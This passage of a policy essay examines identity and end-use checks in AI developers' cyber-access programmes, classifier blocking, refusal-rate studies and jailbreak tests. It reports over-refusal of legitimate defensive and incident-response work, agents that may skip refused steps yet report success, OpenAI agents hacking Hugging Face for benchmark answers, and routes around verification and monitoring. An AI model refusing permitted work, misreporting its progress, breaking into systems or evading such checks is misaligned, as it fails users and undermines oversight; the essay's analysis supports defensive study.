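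By mid-2025, the department had still not issued a final rule. President Trump had revoked the 2023 order behind the AI-training part, but the 2021 order behind the identity checks remained in force.

One objection to checking customers' identities is that criminals would lie. The administrator of First VPN, a service popular with ransomware groups, used at least two false names to buy servers from companies that might otherwise have refused, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*. Supporters can reply that better checks would at least stop the crudest lies, such as the invented person in the reseller experiment. A false identity also leaves records that may connect one account to the next. But a criminal can reuse a convincing identity, so it adds little to the cost of each server.

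Another objection is that attackers would move to hosts outside the United States, and that honest foreign customers might follow them to avoid the paperwork. Extending the checks to foreign resellers would cover companies that resell US services, but not those with no US supplier. However, the move of Volosovik's customers to Cloudflare suggests that some attackers value large mainstream companies enough to risk detection there. Making those companies harder to use would put such attackers at some disadvantage.

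Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. A company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so Americans would have to identify themselves too. The resulting files would be valuable to thieves and to governments looking for dissidents. The exemption might have reduced the problem if it had let companies watch for attacks instead of collecting more documents, though monitoring also intrudes on privacy.

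MaxiDed's suppliers would have learned little about end use even from a perfect identity check, because a merchant could have given a real name and a valid card and still passed the server to someone who wanted it for a botnet.

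## What AI developers check before they allow security work

AI developers already run identity checks like the ones the Commerce Department proposed for cloud companies. They mainly check customers who want riskier help than the public gets, such as a working exploit. The customer proves who they are and describes their work, and the developer then relaxes the classifiers that would otherwise block many of their requests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have such programmes, and each changed its rules during 2026.

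### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers three levels of access, with stricter requirements for more dangerous work.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids |
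| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity, business details, a description of the work | The same, plus proof of professional standing | Identity, business details, authority to test such systems, and why Red Team Access is not enough |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

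Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Some of the accepted proofs of professional standing would be much easier to fake than others. An established testing firm needs only one credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a software flaw. Such a credit proves skill, but one of the attackers in the ShinyHunters case also claimed to have earned bug bounties. A smaller firm must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. The client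 reference is probably the most useful item if Anthropic calls the client, but the firm can instead send a redacted report, which is easier to invent.

Applicants must also attest that they have security controls in place. For Defense Access, these are multi-factor login and replacing API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting long-lived keys. These controls make stolen access less useful, though they don't show what a customer intends to do. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, and a seven-day limit would have forced them to steal a new one at least twice.

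Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use the relaxed models for clients needs separate approval for each service, with a company officer's sign-off. The firm can offer a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work the staff have reviewed, or a product that clients use without directing the model or seeing its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model.

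An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons why an organisation might not get access, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them, and "who the work is ultimately for". Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because these organisations posed a higher risk of passing on or repurposing the capabilities.

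An earlier version of Anthropic's rules included the kind of customers an applicant has among its factors. This is the closest that the three companies' published material on their programmes comes to a question about the end user, but it doesn't cover any particular customer's server. The version online in early December no longer lists these factors, though Anthropic may still apply them.

### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

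OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and later brought it under the name Daybreak. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that a request to find flaws in "my code" could come from a defender or from someone planning a break-in. OpenAI therefore decided to rely more on evidence about the person asking.

Daybreak has two tiers, Blue for most defensive work and Red for advanced testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on the company's own set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which customers can get only through Red, completed 95.0%. For these techniques, nearly all the protection depends on which customers OpenAI approves for Red.

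An individual can normally apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pass an identity check and, according to OpenAI, register a physical security key. For organisations, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-checking company Persona runs a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. After approval, an administrator must switch on access for particular employees or projects.

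OpenAI allows customers to use Daybreak only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Customers may not share or sell their access, or use it in anything they offer to outsiders. In June 2026 OpenAI told companies with outside customers to keep approved security work in a separate organisation or workspace. These companies can now keep it in a separate project instead, but they still may not use their access to provide security services they sell to others.

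A security provider that wants to use Daybreak for its clients has to join a partner programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* offers two routes that closely resemble Anthropic's: products with limited outputs, and managed services in which the partner's trained staff operate the model. Under either route, the partner doesn't pass its model access to the client. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) mentions identity checks, defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight as possible safeguards, depending on the job.

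Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* has similar limits. Only an organisation's internal security teams may use Google's specialised model, and the organisation must track how they use it and may not share or sell access. Google also checks an applicant's security history and "record of ethical operations". These checks could expose a hosting company that has ignored complaints for years, but a new front company would have no record to check.

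### The programmes beside an end-use certificate

| Question | End-use certificate | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | A responsible person at the buyer, sometimes with a government's confirmation | An account owner or administrator, plus a company officer for client work | An administrator submits the application, and users accept the Cyber Abuse Policy |
| Who is the final customer? | A named end user with an address | The applicant; for client work, a description of the service | The applicant; partners agree the scope of each job with the client |
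| What do they promise? | To keep to the declared use and not to resell without permission | To maintain security controls and not to serve clients without approval | To work only on authorised systems and not to share or sell access |
| Who checks later? | Officials, for a small share of sales | Automated monitoring, with human review of some flags | Automated monitoring |
| What follows a breach? | Possible prosecution and closer screening | Narrower access or removal | Loss of access |

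The certificate and the programmes restrict the transfer of different things. A buyer who signs a certificate promises not to pass on the pump, while a Daybreak customer promises not to pass on access to the model. A customer that hardens a server with the model and then leases the server to a ransomware gang has kept that promise, which is the rule most like a limit on re-export. The customer may still have broken other rules, particularly if it knew about the gang.

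Developers can check on customers much more often than export officials can, because a developer's software can examine every request. But the software only monitors how the customer uses the model. An export officer can visit a factory and inspect the pump, while the developer's software can't detect what happens on a server after the agent logs out.

A developer can withdraw access immediately, which may prevent more harm than a prosecution years later. Losing access is a weaker deterrent than prosecution, however, because the customer loses little except the account. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. This allows an honest firm that uploaded the wrong document to correct its mistake, but it also gives dishonest firms a chance to improve their paperwork.

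These published rules don't show how well the programmes work. They give no figures for honest applicants refused or attackers approved, and the available tests of safeguards measure something narrower than either. OpenAI has disclosed one failure, a technical error in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again, but didn't say how many accounts there were or whether any belonged to attackers.

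### The server job under these rules

The attacker with the command-and-control server could ask an agent for patches, closed ports, a proxy and recovery without applying to any of the programmes, and so would never see their questions about identity and purpose. Anthropic tells customers that they can patch known issues without joining its programme. OpenAI also allows patching and general defensive work under standard safeguards. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, writes that any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender, its code-repair agent, with publicly available models. CodeMender covers less of this job because it fixes software more than it configures servers.

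Anthropic requires approval for client work only if the work uses the relaxed safeguards, and it advises firms to keep client traffic that doesn't use them in a separate workspace. A security provider that sells hardening on an ordinary model therefore doesn't need approval. It must still follow Anthropic's general usage policy, but it doesn't have to describe its service or get an officer's signature.

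If the provider did join, the attacker could still be one of its clients. Anthropic's October rules defined a managed service as work on code and systems that the client "owns or operates". Work on the attacker's rented server meets that definition and would also meet OpenAI's requirement of ownership or permission. In its application, Anthropic asks how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. The published requirements do not include an explanation of how the provider finds out what its clients' systems are for.

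Maintaining a command-and-control server breaks OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids customers to use OpenAI's services to help compromise an information system and mentions dual-use work with malicious intent. The policy would justify closing the account once OpenAI knew about the server, but it doesn't help OpenAI discover it.

Monitoring might catch an attacker who uses an agent to install updates on infected computers. An earlier description of Anthropic's safeguards divided activity into prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting flaws. Installing an update is neither, so a classifier based only on the technique would have no basis for flagging it. The developer would have to connect the job to malware written on the same account, or notice evidence such as a list of infected computers in a command's output. A careful attacker can avoid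 leaving either clue.

In a managed service, the provider's staff operate the model and review its work before the client receives it, so they may notice something that the classifiers miss. They could ask, for example, why eight computers call the server every five seconds. OpenAI argues that its partners know their customers' systems. That is plausible for a consulting firm that has spent months working inside a bank, but much less so for a provider that lets anyone order a hardening job online.

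Anthropic and OpenAI could make better use of this by asking each provider how it checks clients' systems and what its staff do after a red flag. Providers could answer without naming their clients. The questions still wouldn't reach providers that use ordinary models, unless the developers also included them in their general terms for companies that sell security work.

### Why developers worry more about direct access

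The exemption for everyday work is deliberate. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can prompt a model directly, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards harmful work. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert cannot do this. Anthropic therefore lets its Mythos 5 model scan business customers' code for flaws and suggest fixes, but those customers cannot prompt the model through the scanner.

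The published attacks support this argument because nearly all the attackers had direct access to a general coding agent. If bandcampro had been able to get only a finished server configuration, the agent could not have proposed new uses for an infected computer. A hardening job also helps an attacker less than an exploit, which can work against thousands of victims. It protects only that attacker's machine, and the attacker could have installed the updates without AI.

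Checking every customer who wants a patch would also delay honest customers, who probably far outnumber the attackers. Even if the check met Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier, a clinic with a known flaw would stay exposed while it waited. Developers are therefore right to put their strictest checks on exploits rather than patches.

But under that argument, risk depends on what the user can get out of the model, which works less well as a measure when the finished output is a changed server. A security agent with administrator access improves a client's protection even if the client never sees a prompt. Anthropic's code scanner requires a person to approve each patch, but that person works for the customer, so their approval can prevent a faulty change but doesn't guard against a malicious customer.

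Some finished outputs are also more dangerous than others. Anthropic's scanner returns details of each flaw along with a suggested fix, and a dishonest customer could use those details to attack anyone else who runs the same code. A plain firewall rule gives the customer nothing comparable. Anthropic limits scans to code that the customer owns, which prevents much of this misuse if Anthropic can enforce the limit.

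### Broad access or narrow vetting

The companies have disagreed about how many people should get their strongest security tools. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed clear criteria, such as identity verification, that software could increasingly apply without individual judgement. OpenAI was then expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

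Anthropic began more narrowly, giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that it added 150 more in June. Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix flaws before attackers could get a similar model. Google gave the same reason for starting with governments and trusted partners. Its programme had more than 650 participants as of September.

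A head start helps defenders only while attackers lack an equivalent model. OpenAI had pointed out in February that many capable models would soon be widely available, including ones that anyone can download. If attackers already have a good substitute, refusing a defender access hurts the defender without hindering the attackers. Good substitutes already exist for hardening, since one of the two strongest models in the SHIELDS tests was downloadable. The case for narrow access is stronger for finding unknown flaws, where a few months' lead could let a power company patch a flaw before anyone exploits it.

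Narrow vetting hurts small organisations most. A clinic is unlikely to be on a list of 200 organisations chosen for their importance, although it could benefit indirectly if a listed company fixes software the clinic uses. Published criteria give it a fairer chance, but attackers can also use them to learn which documents to prepare. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported in July that Google had published no selection criteria. Without them, a false application is harder to prepare, but an honest applicant can't tell what would improve its chances.

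The two approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic now lets individuals with a verified identity apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models. OpenAI reserves Red for approved organisations and requires further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which does not seem to be an objective test. If an application fails verification, support staff can't explain which checks led to the result.

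End-use verification depends more on what the developer asks customers than on how many it approves. A reseller for a bulletproof host could pass a broad identity check under its real name. A reviewer who looked into the reseller's clients might notice the problem, but few reviewers could do this for thousands of applicants, and Anthropic's Red Team reviews were already taking longer than their two-week target.

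### Monitoring and confidentiality

Developers can detect some attacks only by keeping customers' data long enough to compare requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Each version alone may look like a failed or harmless request. Since June 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. This applies even to most business customers who previously had "zero data retention", under which the developer discards prompts and outputs after processing.

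By default, no Anthropic employee can read these records. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log they can't alter tracks each time they do. Anthropic also requires data retention for members of its verification programme, with some exceptions.

Many companies still objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that some hold legal papers or drug-safety reports that only specially cleared staff may read. A company that lets another firm store its data may also have to notify its customers and rewrite contracts. A security provider would have the same problems for every client whose data its agent passes to the model developer.

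OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a way to compare requests without having their own staff read them.

| Arrangement | Where the content stays | What the developer's staff can see | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud company that supplies the model | Flagged conversations | Anthropic's reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | No human review by Anthropic required | The customer |
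| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | On the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The type and severity of an alert | The customer, while OpenAI decides whether to act |

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed the company's zero-retention safety system on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day data-logging rule. Anthropic announced its own alternative the following month, but it was still not generally available in early December. OpenAI now generally requires Private Safety Processing for customers who use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention.

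Both designs work well when someone has stolen an honest customer's key, because the customer is the victim and its staff can recognise unfamiliar activity faster than an outsider could. The designs also suit an honest security provider whose client is an attacker, because the provider knows whose server the agent was working on and can ask the client about it.

Letting customers review their own alerts works badly if the customer is the attacker. Under Anthropic's arrangement, "the alert queue is now yours to staff", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A criminal reseller could ignore its alerts, or use them to learn what Anthropic's software detects. OpenAI keeps more control because it receives the type and severity of each alert and can act on them. But it can't read the requests to check the customer's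 explanation unless the customer agrees to share them.

Anthropic limits its system to eligible organisations and designed it with large banks and other established companies. Few of these companies are likely to be fronts for attackers. They are more likely to have a dishonest employee or an unnoticed criminal client, whom their own security staff may be able to find. Extending the same privacy to every small reseller would be riskier.

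Until the new system is ready, Anthropic lets some organisations use its verification programme for their own security work with zero retention. It has judged these customers safe enough for an exception, but it cannot compare their activity across sessions, which it considers necessary for detecting sophisticated misuse. It would therefore be less likely to notice if it had misjudged one of them.

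Even the 30-day retention period can be too short for an investigation that starts with a seized server. Trend Micro found bandcampro's systems five to nine weeks after the botnet's migration. By then, Anthropic would normally have deleted its records of a similar job, unless its software had flagged the job. A security provider could keep its own brief record of each job for longer, which would reveal much less about honest clients than full logs do.

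## Tests of how often safeguards block defenders or admit attackers

Researchers and developers have measured how often AI models refuse honest security work and how often attackers get past the safeguards. Defenders have also reported their experiences using the models at work. Nearly all of this evidence concerns what a user asks for rather than what the user's system is for.

### Students defending live systems

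The test closest to the server job uses requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, researchers at Scale AI, an AI data company, tested three models from 2024 and analysed 2,390 exchanges, each with one request and one reply. The students wrote the requests while under attack, and the competition allowed the work, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

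The models refused 291 of the 2,390 requests (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6%. Hardening had the highest refusal rate of any task, at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis at 34.3%. The models refused no requests for log analysis.

The refusal rate for hardening requests is probably too high. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, such as "I can't help" or "potentially dangerous", so a reply that gave full instructions along with a warning could count as a refusal. Three of the researchers checked the program by reading 200 replies. It had marked 100 of them as refusals, but the researchers found that 35 of those were not refusals and that it had missed five others. At those error rates, the true rate for hardening would still be about 31%.

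The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of other requests. The refusal rate was 50% when the request also contained an attack-related word such as "exploit", but the published percentages imply that only about ten exchanges contained both kinds of wording.

Students may have been more likely to claim authorisation when they wanted something risky. One, for example, asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. When the researchers removed the claims and sent the requests again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claims themselves caused some refusals. But a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time, and the researchers don't describe resending the original requests unchanged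 for comparison.

The researchers also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. Predictions based on a request's overall meaning scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on attack-related words and claims of authorisation scored 0.57, so the models seem to have reacted more to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones than to particular words.

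These models are two years old and only gave advice, so 43.8% is not a good estimate for a current security agent. A refusal could do more harm in an agent's work, though. A student can rephrase the question, but the researchers warn that an agent may skip the step and still report the job as finished.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than the older Claude Opus 5 does. This helps honest penetration testers, but also attackers like bandcampro, who also claimed to be authorised.

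### What developers count as an error

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable is the version for the general public. Fable's security classifiers work in two stages. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity and picks out traffic that seems related to security. A second AI model then examines that traffic, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. On most of Anthropic's services, a blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user usually still gets an answer.

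Anthropic has published lists of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. The "benign" list includes patching, firewall configuration, general IT administration and disaster planning, while the "prohibited" list includes command-and-control servers and bulletproof hosting. The attacker's request in the server job belongs on both lists, because the task is to patch a command-and-control server. The classifiers can detect what the server is used for only if something in the session reveals it.

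Anthropic's tests have the same limitation. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful examples, leaving no room to improve. To measure mistakes on defensive work, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did. Anthropic's description of the sample does not give its size.

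Because the test used real sessions, Anthropic did not have to guess what defenders ask for. But the grader could judge only what was in the session. If an attacker had asked Opus to patch a command-and-control server without revealing what the server was, the grader would probably have called the session defensive. If the classifier had then let the request through, the test would have counted that as a success.

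Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Fable's classifiers are intended to block penetration testing, so blocking an authorised tester counts as a correct result.

| Customer and request | Correct result for Fable's classifiers | Correct result for end-use verification |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic asks for patches | Allow | Allow |
| Authorised tester asks for an exploit | Block | Allow |
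| Ransomware gang asks for patches | Allow | Decline |
| Ransomware gang asks for ransomware | Block | Decline |

A classifier could therefore get a perfect score on Anthropic's tests and still treat two of these four customers wrongly. Anthropic built the classifiers to stop dangerous techniques, so their error rates can't be used as the error rates of an end-use check.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which makes a disguised attack less likely to succeed. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests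 during routine coding and debugging.

### Attempts to get past the safeguards

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had its own staff and outside testers try to make the model do offensive work. The results below come from SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards.

| Who tried | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
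| Anthropic, without trying to evade the safeguards | Not reported | The safeguards blocked every offensive task |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per task, with the option to go back and try again | 5.4% success, against 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |
| Participants in a public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Participants in a private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
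| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single requests, then one for several malicious steps, but no complete long attack |

The attempts in the public bounty were not independent, because testers learn from their failures and a jailbreak that works once can often be reused. The two successes therefore do not mean that an attacker has a 1 in 50,000 chance of succeeding. The institute also warned that its testing time did not measure how strong the safeguards were.

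Anthropic says most tasks in the automated test were simple and unlike real attacks, and that some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is still useful because Opus 4.8 receives most of the requests Fable blocks. Anthropic aims to keep attackers from using Fable's greater hacking ability, but they may still get some help from the weaker model.

These results are evidence that the safeguards make offensive work much harder to get from Fable. They have little bearing on the server job, because an attacker who wants patches and a firewall does not need a jailbreak.

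### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Security researchers complained about blocked requests soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security researcher, told TechCrunch that asking the model to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the safeguards had sent routine incident-response and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8.

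Anthropic did not dispute that the safeguards caught harmless work. At launch, it said it had tuned them conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In a later statement on access to the models, it acknowledged that many users had complained the safeguards were too broad.

A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK described Anthropic's 5% figure as a false-positive rate and reported seeing many more blocks on legitimate security prompts. The figure is not a false-positive rate, because it includes correct blocks. It also covers sessions on every subject, so the figure and the practitioner's report can both be accurate. If 3% of all sessions involved security, the classifiers could block every one of them and the overall rate would still be under 5%, as long as blocks on other subjects affected less than 2% of all sessions.

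The complaints are good evidence that Fable 5 blocked ordinary defensive work, but people whose requests went through had little reason to post about it. In a small unsigned test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the model blocked 43 of 120 exam questions from a public set, including all 15 on high-school biology but none of the 15 on computer security.

With only 15 questions, a true block rate as high as 18% could have produced no blocks. Exam questions also differ from requests to change a server, so the result does not contradict the researchers' complaints. The test did find a problem for agents: in Claude Code, a blocked request returned an error instead of passing to Opus 4.8. A security agent interrupted this way while replacing a server's firewall rules could leave the server with neither the old rules nor the new ones.

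Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. In July it let Opus 5 look for flaws in source code at all access levels, and it did the same for Fable 5.1 in September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could then expect roughly 60% fewer security-related interventions per session. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the next version, Fable 5.2, made about 60% fewer security blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

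If both reductions applied to the same users, they would now see about 84% fewer blocks than in the summer. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. But fewer blocks do not necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because some of the September reduction probably came from Anthropic's decision to allow a kind of work it used to block. That decision would reduce blocks even if the classifiers were no better at telling requests apart.

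### Responders blocked during an intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the agents as OpenAI models that were trying to get the answers to a hacking benchmark. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to help work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's team first sent a log full of real attack commands and exploit code to leading models hosted by other companies, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable as the models the team tried. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The blocks therefore did not prevent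 the investigation, but Hugging Face does not say how much they delayed it.

Incident response is on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so any such blocks by Fable were mistakes by Anthropic's own definition. A security provider could easily run into the same problem, because an agent that cleans up after a break-in has to read the attacker's commands in the logs. Recently hacked customers need help most urgently, and their sessions look the most like an attack.

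It may be impossible to tell from the log alone whether the person analysing it is the victim or the attacker. The company's identity would have been much better evidence, and a developer could have confirmed it with a phone call. This check has to happen before an emergency, since even Anthropic's two-day target for approving defenders is too slow for a weekend break-in. Hugging Face similarly advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready in advance, but said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

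### Irregular's proposals

Both the student test and the Hugging Face case involve a choice between answering a request and refusing it. Irregular's essay on refusal policy argues that developers can also allow a request and monitor the user, allow it after verification, or refuse it and continue to monitor the user. The verification could range from a phone number to a full check of the customer's identity and business.

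Irregular also suggests provisional access, in which the developer would let a customer begin work and have staff review the pattern of use later. Decisions about access could take into account how long the customer had used the service and how advanced the technique was. Irregular would generally make basic techniques, roughly those taught in an undergraduate degree, easy to get, and ask for verification before giving expert help.

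The essay reports no test of these ideas, and none of the tests above compares them with simply refusing. The ideas would fail in some cases. A check of the account's history would probably have cleared the attacker in the OALABS logs, who used a stolen Claude installation. The complexity rule would let nearly all hardening through, because installing updates and closing ports require only basic skills.

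Provisional access works best when the developer can review an account before the harm is done. An attacker who uses a provisional account to write malware over several weeks may lose access before the malware is ready. But if an agent can harden an attacker's server in an afternoon, a review two weeks later comes too late to withhold that help. It could still stop the attacker from getting the next round of updates.

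A developer could randomly assign new business customers either to verification at the start or to provisional access with a review after two weeks, then compare how many honest customers gave up in each group. Real attackers would probably be too rare to compare in the same way, so the developer would also need to hire testers to pose as attackers and get as much done as they can before the review.

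Irregular's advice to monitor refused requests as well as allowed ones would be useful even without an experiment. A developer could estimate what share of its refusals affected honest people, a figure it can't get from public complaints, by having people examine a random sample of refusals each month and contact some of the customers.

### A direct test of end-use verification

None of the tests described above measures whether an agent given a working server notices what the server is for. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did. That habit is useful, but the evidence for it comes from what users wrote, and an attacker who requests patches can leave out the goal.

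A direct test would use pairs of servers that need the same work but serve different purposes. In each pair, the software, the missing updates and the customer's order should be as similar as possible, so that the agent cannot pass by reacting to alarming words.

| Job | Honest version | Attacker's version | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a small web server | Monitors a company's own equipment | Controls eight hijacked computers | Who owns the machines that call in |
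| Harden a server running Sliver | Authorised attack simulation | Attacks on companies that never agreed | Confirmation from the client |
| Restore a server after an outage | Researchers' sinkhole | Botnet controller | Whether it sends orders to the infected machines |
| Set up backups for a database | Incident responder's copy of stolen records | Thief's copy | Confirmation from the company that lost them |
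| Put a proxy in front of a reseller's server | Ordinary small businesses as clients | A ransomware gang as a client | Abuse complaints and the reseller's own records |

The test would run on an isolated network, with simulated computers calling the servers and invented people in the records. Someone would play the customer and answer the agent's questions, truthfully or not. Another person would play the client, whom the agent or a reviewer could phone, so that the test measures more than how well the agent judges the customer's story.

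Different people should build the servers and train or adjust the agent, since the agent might otherwise learn the builders' habits instead of signs of an attack. In some pairs of servers, the builders should remove every difference the agent could find between the two. If the agent still flags the attacker's version more often, it is probably reacting to a difference the builders left by accident. For other pairs, testers who know how the check works should get a day to prepare the attacker's server, as a real attacker could.

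Scoring should cover every kind of response, from asking a question to recommending a report, not just refusals. For example, asking who owns the computers that call in would be a good response to both versions of the first pair. The testers should also record when the agent responds, because noticing a botnet after finishing the backups is much less useful than noticing it before.

The test should also measure how much the agent intrudes on honest customers. The builders could put a file of invented patient records on each server and log whether the agent opens it. Reporting these intrusions next to the agent's score would reveal whether it catches more attackers by reading every customer's files. Running the same agent without any instruction to check the server's purpose would show how many more attackers it catches with the check, and how often the check stops it from finishing honest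 work.

Measuring the catch rate would take a moderate number of servers. If an agent caught 90 of 100 attackers, the true rate for similar servers would probably be between about 82% and 95%. Measuring the false-positive rate would take far more. In the earlier worked example, a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,100 would justify declining on one flag. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, testers would need about 3,300 honest servers with no false flags.

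These tests need a variety of honest servers. Copying ten servers 330 times each would not be enough, because an agent that assesses one server correctly will probably assess most of its copies correctly too. Security providers could let the agent examine servers that belong to customers they know well, with those customers' consent. Those customers should include recently hacked companies and penetration testers.
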